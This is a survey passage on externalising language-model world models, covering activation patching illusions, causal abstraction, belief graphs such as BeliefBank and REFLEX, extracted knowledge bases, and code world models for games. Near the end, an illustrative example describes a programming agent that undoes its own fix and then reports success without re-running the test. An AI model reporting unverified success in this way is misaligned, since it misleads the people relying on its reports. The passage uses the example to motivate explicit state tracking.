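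Changing one place at a time also misses other interactions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses an idealised network where each site feeds the next through a weighted sum plus a constant, and the output depends on the sites through polynomials of up to the third degree. Patching one site at a time cannot detect 30% of the independent components such a dependence can have when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five. Patching sites together can detect such components, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

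### Information in several layers

A related difficulty is that a network can write the same information more than once. Othello-GPT does this with its board, so the experimenters had to edit it at several layers. Facts about landmarks also seem to be spread across layers. To get clear results from causal tracing, researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together, ten in some of Meng and colleagues' experiments and five in Hase and colleagues'. Causal tracing can therefore identify a range of layers without showing that any one of them holds the fact.

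The words of the prompt also remain in place during an intervention. If researchers change the tower's location at layer 10, layer 15 still receives vectors from positions that encode the name "Eiffel Tower" and may retrieve Paris again. Intervening at more layers prevents this but makes it harder to claim that only one thing has changed. Each extra change can also disturb something else that the vectors encode.

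### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can create a combination of values that the network never produces by itself. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal, either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a later unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1)$$

The expression in brackets is −1 on every ordinary input, so this unit is inactive. Researchers who patch only the second number can produce (1, −1), which changes the unit's value to 1. If that unit affects the output, the patch will seem to show what the second number does, but the effect comes from a unit the network doesn't normally use.

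Intervening on a model can produce unnatural activations that switch on parts of the network that are otherwise inactive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these parts hidden pathways. Researchers may wrongly conclude that such a pathway explains the model's ordinary behaviour. Unnatural activations are not always a problem, since what is unusual about them may not affect the later layers.

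Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching along a direction can do this in a particularly deceptive way. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. From an input $x$ it computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The third value alone determines the output. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

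Take one run with the input 3, where the hidden values are (3, 0, 3), and another with the input 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Patching $h_3$ from the second run into the first changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching only $h_1$ does nothing, and neither does patching only $h_2$, which is zero in both runs. But patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes

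$$0\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 3 = 5$$

The patch uses the difference in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$. It works perfectly without changing the value that carries the number through the network.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In one of their sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody, and the network should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the network tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and had identified the parts that pass this information on. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries this information, once in a feed-forward block that plays little part in the task and once in the residual stream. They measured how much of the network's preference for the right name a patch removed. At 100%, the network has no preference on average, and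 above that it favours the wrong name.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| A direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

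Patching the whole block slightly helped the network, but one direction within it seemed to account for nearly half of the preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, as one would expect if that part had been activating another, dormant part. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching that direction is a good example of a successful intervention, because the researchers knew from other experiments what the variable was and where to expect it.

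The distinction between real and illusory directions is less clear than the small example suggests. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the example's three hidden values would make the illusory direction look like the real one. They call the direction in GPT-2 an illusion based on what is known about the model's separate components, such as the block that contributes little as a whole. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes their conclusions.

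The argument also applies to editing facts, such as the one about the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in almost any layer.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

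Researchers often want to show that a network follows a particular algorithm, not just that it uses one variable. For example, they may want to show that it first identifies the pattern of names in a sentence and then selects one. Causal abstraction is a formal standard for such claims. Under this standard, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to the same output.

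Two sentences can name the same two people in different orders. In the pattern ABAB, A gives something to B, and in ABBA, B gives something to A. If we run the algorithm on the ABAB sentence but copy in the pattern from the ABBA sentence, its answer changes from B to A. We then make the corresponding patch in the network and check whether its answer changes in the same way. The share of such tests that the network passes is its interchange intervention accuracy.

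To find the patch that corresponds to a variable such as "the pattern", researchers need a mapping $\phi$ that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. They replace the values of those coordinates and then reverse the mapping. Most studies allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible mapping.

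Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on $\phi$ the standard is almost empty. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
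- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to stand for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can contain the algorithm itself. It can in effect work out the input, run the algorithm and pick an activation that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg exclude a similar trick in their definition of a world model by requiring the function that reads it to be simple.

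The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly lose no information about the input if they compute with exact numbers. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. The last assumption turned out to be unnecessary in their experiments, which trained flexible mappings on Pythia, a family of language models, using the task with the two names. The mappings reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples even for networks with random weights, which cannot do the task.

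The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find such a mapping from a limited number of examples. In a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one of the three algorithms scored about 50% with every mapping tested, probably because even the most flexible one was not powerful enough. Still, a perfect score with a flexible mapping is no evidence that the network follows the algorithm.

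The usual reply is to restrict the mapping, and the same experiments support doing so. With linear mappings, accuracy on the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to 100% only at the end of training. They accept that the restriction avoids the problem, but using linear mappings relies on the assumption that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. If it doesn't, linear mappings will miss them. There is also no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

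*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the approach and considers which mappings should count. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use clearly nonlinear codes, but according to the paper, no pretrained large language model was known at the time to store a causal variable in one. Linear mappings are therefore a reasonable default for language models. The choice of variable also matters. Othello-GPT's representation of the board looked nonlinear when researchers probed for the discs' colours, but linear when they probed for a different variable.

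### What researchers can change, and in which models

Several interventions on language models have come close to the clean standard. Swapping "France" for "China" in Claude's activations changed four different answers to fit the new country, much more than ROME usually achieves. Setting a chatbot's representation of its user to a lower income changed the flights it offered, and rewriting "reward" as "penalty" in a description of Claude's activations shifted its choice of number. In each case, the researchers predicted an effect beyond the edit itself. But these effects lasted only as long as the intervention, and the predictions covered only a handful of questions. No method can yet change a fact in the weights and update everything that depends on it to match.

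All of these interventions require access to a network's activations or weights. Anthropic can make them on Claude, but outside researchers can only give a closed model inputs and read its outputs. Cohen and colleagues could not use ROME on GPT-3 because nobody outside OpenAI could edit its weights, so they put the new facts in the prompt instead. GPT-3 gave the best average results in the study, but the experiment could not show what editing its weights would have done.

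## How can a model's beliefs be written out as a graph?

The first way of externalising a world model requires only the ability to question the language model, so it works even when the weights are secret. Researchers ask the model many related questions and assemble its answers into a graph. Each node is a statement labelled true or false, with a confidence, and the links are logical rules that connect the statements. In this work, a model "believes" a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true. This definition leaves open whether the graph matches anything inside the network.

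A model's answers to related questions often conflict. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) mentions a version of Llama-2 with 70 billion weights that answered yes both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not an organism. Once both answers are in a graph, a program can detect the contradiction and look for a way to remove it.

### BeliefBank

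In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) put thousands of yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants to Macaw, a version of T5 trained to answer questions. They stored each answer as a sentence, a true-or-false label and a weight, such as ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). The rules came from outside the model. They took most of them from ConceptNet, a public collection of common-sense facts, and checked them by hand. The 2,612 rules include implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and exclusions, such as "nothing is both a dog and a bird". Each rule also has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it.

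A program called a constraint solver then searches for the set of truth values $t$ with the lowest total cost:

$$\text{cost}(t)=\sum_s c_s\,[t_s\neq l_s]+\sum_r c_r\,[t\text{ breaks }r]$$

Here $l_s$ is the model's answer for statement $s$, $c_s$ is its confidence in that answer, and $c_r$ is the penalty for breaking rule $r$. A square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The solver therefore incurs a penalty for each answer it changes and each rule it leaves broken.

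Suppose a model holds the belief "a swallow is a bird" with weight 0.9 and "a swallow has gills" with weight 0.6, and breaking the rule that no bird has gills carries a penalty of 0.8. We can reject the first belief, reject the second, or keep both and accept the penalty.

| Repair | Cost |
|---|---|
| Drop "a swallow is a bird" | 0.9 |
| Drop "a swallow has gills" | 0.6 |
| Keep both statements and break the rule | 0.8 |

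Dropping the belief that swallows have gills carries the lowest penalty, and in this case it is also correct. But the solver relies only on these weights, so one more false belief can change the result. Suppose the model also believes that swallows breathe underwater, with weight 0.5, and there is a second rule that anything that breathes underwater has gills, with a penalty of 0.7 for breaking it. Dropping the belief about gills now also requires either dropping the belief about breathing underwater, for a total penalty of 1.1, or breaking the second rule, for a total of 1.3. Breaking the first rule still carries a penalty of only 0.8, so the solver keeps the beliefs that a swallow is a bird and that it has gills.

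In the experiment, Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but it also believed that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linked these properties to cats, and together they outweighed the rule that nothing can be both a rat and a cat, so the solver concluded that a rat is a cat.

BeliefBank also puts some of the stored beliefs into the prompt when it asks Macaw a new question. Macaw wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Adding beliefs can also cause errors. When the prompt included the false belief that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

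The researchers measured consistency as the share of rules the system obeyed, counting only rules whose condition it believed to be met. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true statements that get a "yes".

| System | Consistency | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 72.5% | 69.3% |
| With relevant reminders | 81.0% | 79.5% |
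| With the solver | 96.0% | 85.8% |
| With both | 97.0% | 86.6% |

Macaw's main fault was accepting too many false statements. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Exclusion rules are well suited to catching such errors.

Much of the gain in accuracy comes from the rules themselves. People had checked the rules, and the researchers had used them to infer many of the correct labels from a smaller, hand-labelled set. Answers that followed the rules were therefore likely to match the labels.

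### Rules that come from the model

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, removed the need for handwritten rules about the subject. Their system, REFLEX, uses Entailer, a T5 model with 11 billion weights that some of the same researchers had earlier trained to explain its answers. One question asks whether heating ice changes its chemical make-up, leaves a puddle or makes the ice even colder. REFLEX handles it as follows:

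1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. It asks the model for premises that would together imply the statement. Here the model wrote that heating ice melts it and that melting ice results in a puddle.
3. It asks the model whether each premise is true and whether the premises really imply the statement, and records the model's confidence in both.
4. It adds the opposite of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true, and a rule that one of the options must be right.
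5. It treats the premises as new statements and repeats the process, up to five levels deep.
6. It gives the whole graph to a constraint solver.

The model labelled as true both premises about the ice and the rule that they imply a puddle, but it labelled as false the claim that heating ice leaves a puddle. The repair with the lowest penalty was to change that last label to true, which gave the right answer.

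A graph has more than 350 nodes on average. The solver takes less than a millisecond per question, but building the graph takes about ten seconds if the queries to the model run in parallel and several minutes if they run one after another.

On three collections of multiple-choice questions, consistency rose from 85.7–88.2% to 95.9–96.6%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on one collection, from 74.0% to 75.0% on another and from 80.2% to 80.0% on the third. The comparison with BeliefBank suggests that making a model's answers agree with each other does little to make them true unless the rules bring in reliable information from elsewhere.

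An analysis of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong found that in about 30% of them, the graph lacked a rule it needed. When asked which organ a person cannot survive losing, REFLEX chose a lung over the liver because the graph didn't include the fact that a person can live with one lung. In another 30%, the model was too confident in a false belief, or the graph contained too little evidence against it. About 10% involved bad rules. For example, the model reasoned that because some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

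REFLEX takes its answer from the repaired graph, so the graph contains the actual reasons for the whole system's answer. Kassner and colleagues make no claim about how the network arrives at its own answers.

### Contradictions in newer models

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) used a similar method on newer open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Each model was given a "case file", such as a meeting schedule with limits on room capacity, and several linked questions. The model had to label each statement as following from the file, contradicting it or undetermined. After every answer, a solver checked whether all the answers so far could be true together. If not, the solver picked out a group of conflicting answers, and the model revised one or more of them.

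The five models that took all the tests gave jointly consistent answers to only 46% to 56% of the question sets without the solver, and to 88% to 94% with checking and repair. Checking and repair also raised accuracy on single questions from 74–80% to 79–85%, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it nearly as much. Step-by-step reasoning still left 40% to 50% of the sets inconsistent, so answering more questions correctly did not make the models much more consistent.

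A model could avoid contradictions by answering "undetermined" every time, but Salla and colleagues report that the share of such answers barely changed. The translation from answers into logic was right in about 93% of the cases they checked, so translation errors may explain some of the contradictions the solver found or missed. Because all the premises were in the prompt, the results measure how coherently a model reads a document, not how coherent its stored knowledge is.

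A model's confidences can conflict, just as its answers can. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a test that asks a model for the probabilities of related future events and checks whether a single probability distribution could produce them all. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) scores a belief by whether the model also answers questions about neighbouring facts correctly. Such tests can expose a bad report of a belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that passing them is closer to failing to refute the report than to proving that the model holds the belief.

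### A hundred million statements

BeliefBank and REFLEX start from particular questions, so they reveal only beliefs relevant to those questions. A group in Dresden tries to extract everything a model can state, using a procedure described in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025). A program prompts the model to list everything it can about one person or thing, as triples of subject, relation and object. The program then does the same for every named person or thing among the objects, and so on. A run on GPT-4o-mini started from the engineer Vannevar Bush and collected 101 million triples in 27 hours, for $3,500. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 on a run of similar size with GPT-4.1.

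In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined the graph from GPT-4.1. They had another language model check a sample of triples against web search results, and it judged 75% true. The share did not fall as the program moved from the starting point to more obscure subjects.

The graph also shows one-directional knowledge on a large scale. Spouse and sibling relationships are mutual, but the graph contained both directions for only 16% of its statements about spouses and 23% of those about siblings. To find out whether the program had simply not asked for the missing statements, Ghosh and colleagues put 100 of the missing spouse questions to GPT-4.1 directly. It gave the missing name 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time, and otherwise made something up.

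Some properties of a model's knowledge appear only in totals. Among people in the graph with a stated nationality, 31.5% were American, although the United States has 4.3% of the world's population. The graph had 39.5 female nurses for every male nurse, but only 0.38 female software engineers for every male one. Overall it had 1.16 women for every man, while ChatGPT, when asked directly, answered that it would know more males. However, the graph gives a gender for only about 22% of people, so the ratio may reflect when GPT-4.1 mentions gender as much as whom it has information about. The graph also shows roughly when the training data ends, since recorded deaths become rare from June 2024, the month of GPT-4.1's official cutoff.

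Some errors in such a graph come from the program that builds it, not from the model. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples that they could not confirm. The object was wrong in 32 of them. Nine had a dubious relation, probably because the program had merged relations with similar names. For example, it had treated "founder" and "founder of" as the same, which makes the graph list companies as the founders of people.

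In November 2026, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski released a tool that builds such a graph from almost any current model, on a topic the user chooses (*GPTKB Studio*, 2026). It gives each person or thing an identifier, so that five names for San Francisco's rail system share one node, while Adobe the company and adobe the building material have separate nodes. Users can inspect every decision to merge two names. In a sample of 61 merges, 78% were correct, with a margin of error from 66% to 89%. One mistake merged the German word for "sun god" with Shamash, a particular sun god.

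The largest run, on Germany, took Google's Gemma 4 more than six days and produced 223,237 triples. A smaller run showed that GPT-6-Luna places the two wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near its base instead of its top. Gemma 4 gave 63,900 facts about San Francisco when asked in Spanish and 51,200 when asked in English. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the method, notes that the wording of the prompt also affects the answers. A graph of this kind is therefore a lower bound on what a model could state.

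### Causes and influences

The links in a graph can also stand for causes. *CauScientist* (2026) prompts a language model with a list of variables and asks for the direct causes of each, without any cycles. *Causal-aware Large Language Models* (2025) stores answers of this kind in a table, with a 1 wherever one thing causes another. In its example, an agent gathers materials and makes tools. The table contains sensible links from trees to wood and from wood to a wooden pickaxe, but also a link from trees to stone. The system treats the table as a first draft and corrects it later.

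A causal graph is hard to check when nobody knows the right one. In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) ask models to fill in the steps between a cause and its effect, then compare the resulting links with a database of 1,560 scientifically validated pairs. A link missing from the database may still be correct, so this check works better for confirming links than for rejecting them.

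Other graphs have graded links. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) asks a language model how the beliefs of a resident facing a wildfire affect each other. Each link has a number, where a value between 0 and 1 means that the two beliefs weaken each other and a value above 1 means that they strengthen each other. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) uses small networks of beliefs, with three or four supporting beliefs on average, to simulate how a person's opinion shifts during a debate. These graphs describe the beliefs of an imagined person, which may differ from what the language model itself would answer.

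### Correcting a belief

In a belief graph, one can change a single label, run the solver again and see exactly which other labels change and which rules caused the changes. Such a clean intervention is difficult inside a network. If somebody fixes "a swallow is a bird" as true and makes the rule about gills unbreakable, the solver must label "a swallow has gills" as false, however confident the model is in that statement.

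Kassner and colleagues tried this on a small scale with BeliefBank. After the first tenth of the questions, a person corrected all the false beliefs stored, six on average. By the end, accuracy and consistency were each two percentage points higher, on top of the improvement from the corrected beliefs themselves. In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022), a simulated user responds to each wrong answer by supplying a fact the system needed, which the system stores and can retrieve for later questions. Neither experiment shows how well ordinary users would find errors, and Kassner and colleagues did no formal user study of REFLEX.

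All these corrections change the stored beliefs but not the network's weights. Anyone who queries the model without the graph will still get the answer that swallows have gills. REFLEX suggests passing corrections back to the network by fine-tuning or editing it, which would bring back the problem of ripple effects.

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) built a belief graph by changing a network's weights. They took small models with about 100 million weights, adjusted the weights to reverse one answer, and drew a link to every other answer that changed as a result. For one set of 10,444 statements, this produced 1.88 million links, and the connections between statements seemed essentially random. For one statement in twenty, reversing the answer made at least 211 previously correct answers wrong. Edits to weights often change answers about unrelated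 facts, so some of these links may come from the crude editing method. REFLEX instead takes its links from a model's answers when it is asked about them, and these can be quite different from the links found by editing its weights.

### What does not fit into a graph

A label of true or false hides uncertainty. REFLEX's graphs do define a probability for every combination of labels. One computes $e^{-\text{cost}}$ for each combination and divides by the total. For the swallow with two beliefs and one rule, this gives:

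| Is a bird | Has gills | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.6 | 33.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | 27.6% |
| No | Yes | 0.9 | 25.0% |
| No | No | 1.5 | 13.7% |

The solver returns the first row, in which the swallow has no gills. But the two rows in which it has gills add up to 52.6%, so by the graph's own probabilities, gills are slightly more likely than not. REFLEX rescales the model's confidences before using them, so its figures would differ, but the best single combination can still hide that two answers were almost equally likely.

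Short statements also lose their context. When asked which kind of reservoir could always provide fresh water, REFLEX rejected mountain glaciers because it assigned high confidence to the statement that glaciers will not always be there.

Graphs represent continuous quantities poorly. A graph can contain the statement that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, but it would need a separate statement for each other altitude, or a formula, which is not a link between statements. In the graph from GPT-4.1, the relation "children" sometimes leads to a name and sometimes to a number, and nothing connects the two.

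Graphs of facts also have trouble with time. One of the false triples from GPT-4.1 lists William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. Even with the right district, the statement would have been more than a century out of date. Adding dates to statements still doesn't give the graph a procedure for working out the next state from the present one. A causal graph that rules out cycles also needs separate nodes for each moment to represent feedback, such as when foxes reduce the number of rabbits and the shortage of rabbits then reduces the number of foxes.

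Much of what a language model can do, such as translating a poem or continuing a game of chess, does not consist of statements. No list of yes-or-no answers about poetry or chess would reproduce these skills. A program can represent rules for how things change and carry them out, so it is a more natural form for that part of a world model.

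## What changes when the world model is written as a program?

In the second way of externalising a world model, a language model writes a program that represents the situation, and separate software runs it. The language model only has to describe the situation correctly, because the software does the calculating.

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposed this division of labour for probabilistic programs, which are programs that make random choices. The language model translates each sentence into code. Background knowledge becomes a definition, an observation becomes a condition that the situation must meet, and a question becomes a query. Inference software then calculates how probable each answer is, given the conditions. The language model can also write the definitions, so nobody has to prepare a program for the subject in advance. The paper's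 examples cover tug-of-war matches, family trees, objects on a kitchen table and people with plans. These are small demonstrations and do not measure how often the translation succeeds.

### A tug of war

In a simplified version of the tug-of-war example, each player's strength is 1 or 3 with equal chance. The stronger player wins, and a match between equals can go either way. A language model might translate a short conversation like this:

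| Sentence | Code |
|---|---|
| Every player is either weak or strong. | `strength[p] = choice([1, 3])` |
| The stronger player wins. | `beats(p, q) = strength[p] > strength[q]`, with a coin toss for ties |
| A beat B. | `condition(beats(A, B))` |
| Will A beat C, a new player? | `query(beats(A, C))` |

The software considers every combination of strengths for A and B and multiplies its probability by the chance that A would win.

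| A's strength | B's strength | Probability before the match | Chance that A wins | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The products add up to 0.5, and A is strong in the two rows that contribute 0.375 of this. After the win, A is therefore strong with probability 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. A strong player beats a new player with probability 0.75 and a weak one does so with probability 0.25, so A's chance against C is

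$$0.75\times 0.75+0.25\times 0.25=0.625$$

### Learning that A is weak, or making A weak

Suppose A tears a muscle after the match, and we represent this by setting A's strength to 1 by hand. A's chance against C falls to 0.25, because A can now win only if C is also weak and A wins the coin toss.

Setting a variable by hand is an intervention. Conditioning means taking a new observation into account, and it can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that, instead of the injury, we learn that A was weak all along. A's chance against C is again 0.25, but B must now be weak too, because A beat B and a weak player can beat only another weak player. We learn nothing about B from the injury, because it happened after the match.

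| What we know or do | A is strong | B is strong | A beats C | B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| We see A beat B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| We then learn that A was weak all along | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| We instead set A's strength to 1 after the match | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Conditioning on an observation can change what we infer about its causes, while setting a variable by intervention affects only what depends on that variable.

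Like a belief graph, a program allows clean interventions that are hard to make inside a neural network. If we change A's strength, every result the program computes from it changes too. The old value can remain only if the language model wrote the same fact into the program twice. But the intervention shows only what follows in the program, which may not match what the language model itself represents.

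### Code world models

If there are recordings of how an environment behaves, software can test the program against them. Researchers call a program of this kind a code world model and usually build it in four steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the environment and some recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It then writes a program that should reproduce them.
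2. Software runs the program on the recorded states and actions and compares its predictions with what happened.
3. The language model receives the failed tests and repairs the program. This step repeats until every test passes or the budget runs out.
4. A planner uses the finished program to try out actions before taking them in the real environment.

WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) was an early system of this kind. It kept its candidate programs in a tree and chose which one the language model should improve next. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), which presents a similar method developed at the same time, describes WorldCoder as learning from interaction in two grid worlds and transferring what it learned to variants of the same task.

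*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) extended the method to games with chance and hidden cards. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and five recorded playthroughs, and had it write the game in Python. The planner, Monte Carlo tree search, ran 1,000 simulations in the program before each move, concentrating on the more promising continuations. The team tested ten games, four of which they had invented so that Gemini could not have seen them in training.

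In five of the games, both players see everything. Gemini wrote accurate programs for all five, and the resulting agent played about as well as one that planned with the game's true code. In all five, it also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing without a program.

The other five games have hidden information, so the language model also had to write a function that proposes a hidden history, such as a deal of the cards, consistent with what a player has seen. The table shows how the programs did on new games when the recordings had shown the language model the hidden information.

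| Game | Tests of the rules passed | Tests of the hidden history passed | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4.4 |
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war (invented) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

Lehrach and colleagues attribute the poor result for gin rummy to its multi-stage scoring, which is hard to get right from a few recordings. The agent still matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in every game with hidden information except Hand of war. In gin rummy, this is weak evidence of the program's quality, because Gemini played very badly and often forfeited.

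The comparison shows that a language model can write down rules that it applies unreliably when it plays. Gary Marcus complained that ChatGPT could explain a chess rule and then break it. Once a rule is written into a program, the software applies it every time. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of an explicit world model, because only the agent with the program had a planner searching through thousands of moves.

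### A rule that the tests miss

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a planner can use a game program without further training as soon as the program runs, but that this assumes the program's rules are correct. A program can pass every test on recorded games and still have incorrect rules.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) first confirms that the method works on simple games. An agent with a program and a planner won 29 games of Connect Four and lost one against the same language model playing directly. The paper then adds a tie-break to a small war game, so that the side with more material wins at the move limit. The tie-break decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones.

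A program without this rule can score 100% on the usual check, which uses random games, and it is still right at least 98% of the time on the positions that the planner visits. But in 4,800 games against an agent with the true rules, an agent with the incomplete rules scored 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both agents had the true rules. For these games, Aguilar Martín used a hand-built agent that plays like one with the incomplete program, so that the missing rule would be the only difference between the two agents. A test with programs written by a language model confirmed the effect.

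The expected harm depends on how many random games the check includes:

$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost}\times(1-r)^N$$

Here $r$ is the share of random games in which the rule matters, $N$ is the number of games checked, and the play cost is the loss in win rate if the rule is missing, here 0.091. With $r = 0.025$ and $N = 100$, the check misses the rule about 8% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.007. If the rule mattered in only one random game in 1,000, the same check would miss it about 90% of the time, and the expected loss would be 0.082.

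The formula covers only rules that never come up in the recordings. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, two sizes of GPT-5.4 correctly coded the rules that the description stated, but failed to work out the missing rule even from examples chosen to show it. They were translating the description into code rather than discovering how the game worked, so completing the description was a better remedy than adding more recordings.

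The choice of recorded games also matters. Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon and gave an agent a faulty function for inferring the game's hidden state. The function made no errors in 8,156 checks on random games, yet the agent lost every game it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner exposed four errors. Ordinary test games hardly revealed a similar weakness in the networks trained on chess.

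### A rose with 26 petals

A program can also represent a picture. *Coding DINO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to rebuild images as programs. One of these programs, a script for the 3D software Blender, draws a rose and sets the number of petals with the line `N = 26`, so a person can change that number and render the rose again. For a video, a single program generates all the frames from a shared set of objects and rules for how they move.

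Yu and colleagues first trained Qwen3.8, an open model with 27 billion weights, on successful examples from a larger model. They then trained it to write a program, look at the rendered result and revise the code. This second stage needed no correct program to copy, because the reward measured how closely the final render matched the original, using depth estimates and features from DINO, a vision network.

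The trained model, CodingDINO, ranked first on ten of the twelve main measures across six benchmarks. It was weakest on 3D scenes in Blender, where its similarity score was 0.887, compared with 0.941 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.436 for the model it started from. A version of CodingDINO that saw no renders kept 85.4% of the quality on average, so it had learned more than how to correct its drafts.

A close match does not guarantee that the program has a useful structure. One program might draw the petals in a loop that runs N times, and another might list 26 separate shapes. Both would produce the same rose and earn the same reward, but only the first would let somebody change the number of petals by editing one line. The reward also cannot show whether the program is right about things that aren't in the picture, such as how the petals would bend if somebody touched them.

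### Explicit state in agents

An agent that uses a language model to carry out long tasks must track more than the rules of a game. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) divide such an agent's world model into seven components and propose an explicit form for each.

| Component | In current agents | Proposed form |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | Implicit in the weights and partly unreliable | Knowledge graph |
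| Tools and actions | Descriptions in ordinary language | Preconditions and effects in a planning language |
| How the environment responds | Whatever the tools return | State machine or learned dynamics |
| The agent's own abilities | Fragmentary, with confidence in single steps | Register of capabilities |
| Users and other agents | Implicit and partial | Explicit models of each |
| The task | Reconstructed at each call to the language model | Maintained statement of the goal |
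| Causes and effects | Largely absent | Causal graph |

The language model would propose an action, symbolic software would check it against these records, and the agent would update the records after acting. If an observation contradicted a record, the agent would have to withdraw the old entry, not just add a new one.

Upreti and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that has to fix a failing test. It changes a "<" to "<=", runs the test and sees a different failure. Its next edit accidentally restores the "<", and it then reports success without running the test again. An explicit record of the agent's edits and their purpose would let a program detect that the second edit had undone the first.

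They predict that agents with explicit world models will do better at tasks such as remembering earlier states and revising plans. They have not tested this, and they accept that a purely neural agent might do as well. Not every form in the table would be readable, either, since "learned dynamics" could mean another neural network, which would be as hard to inspect as the language model.

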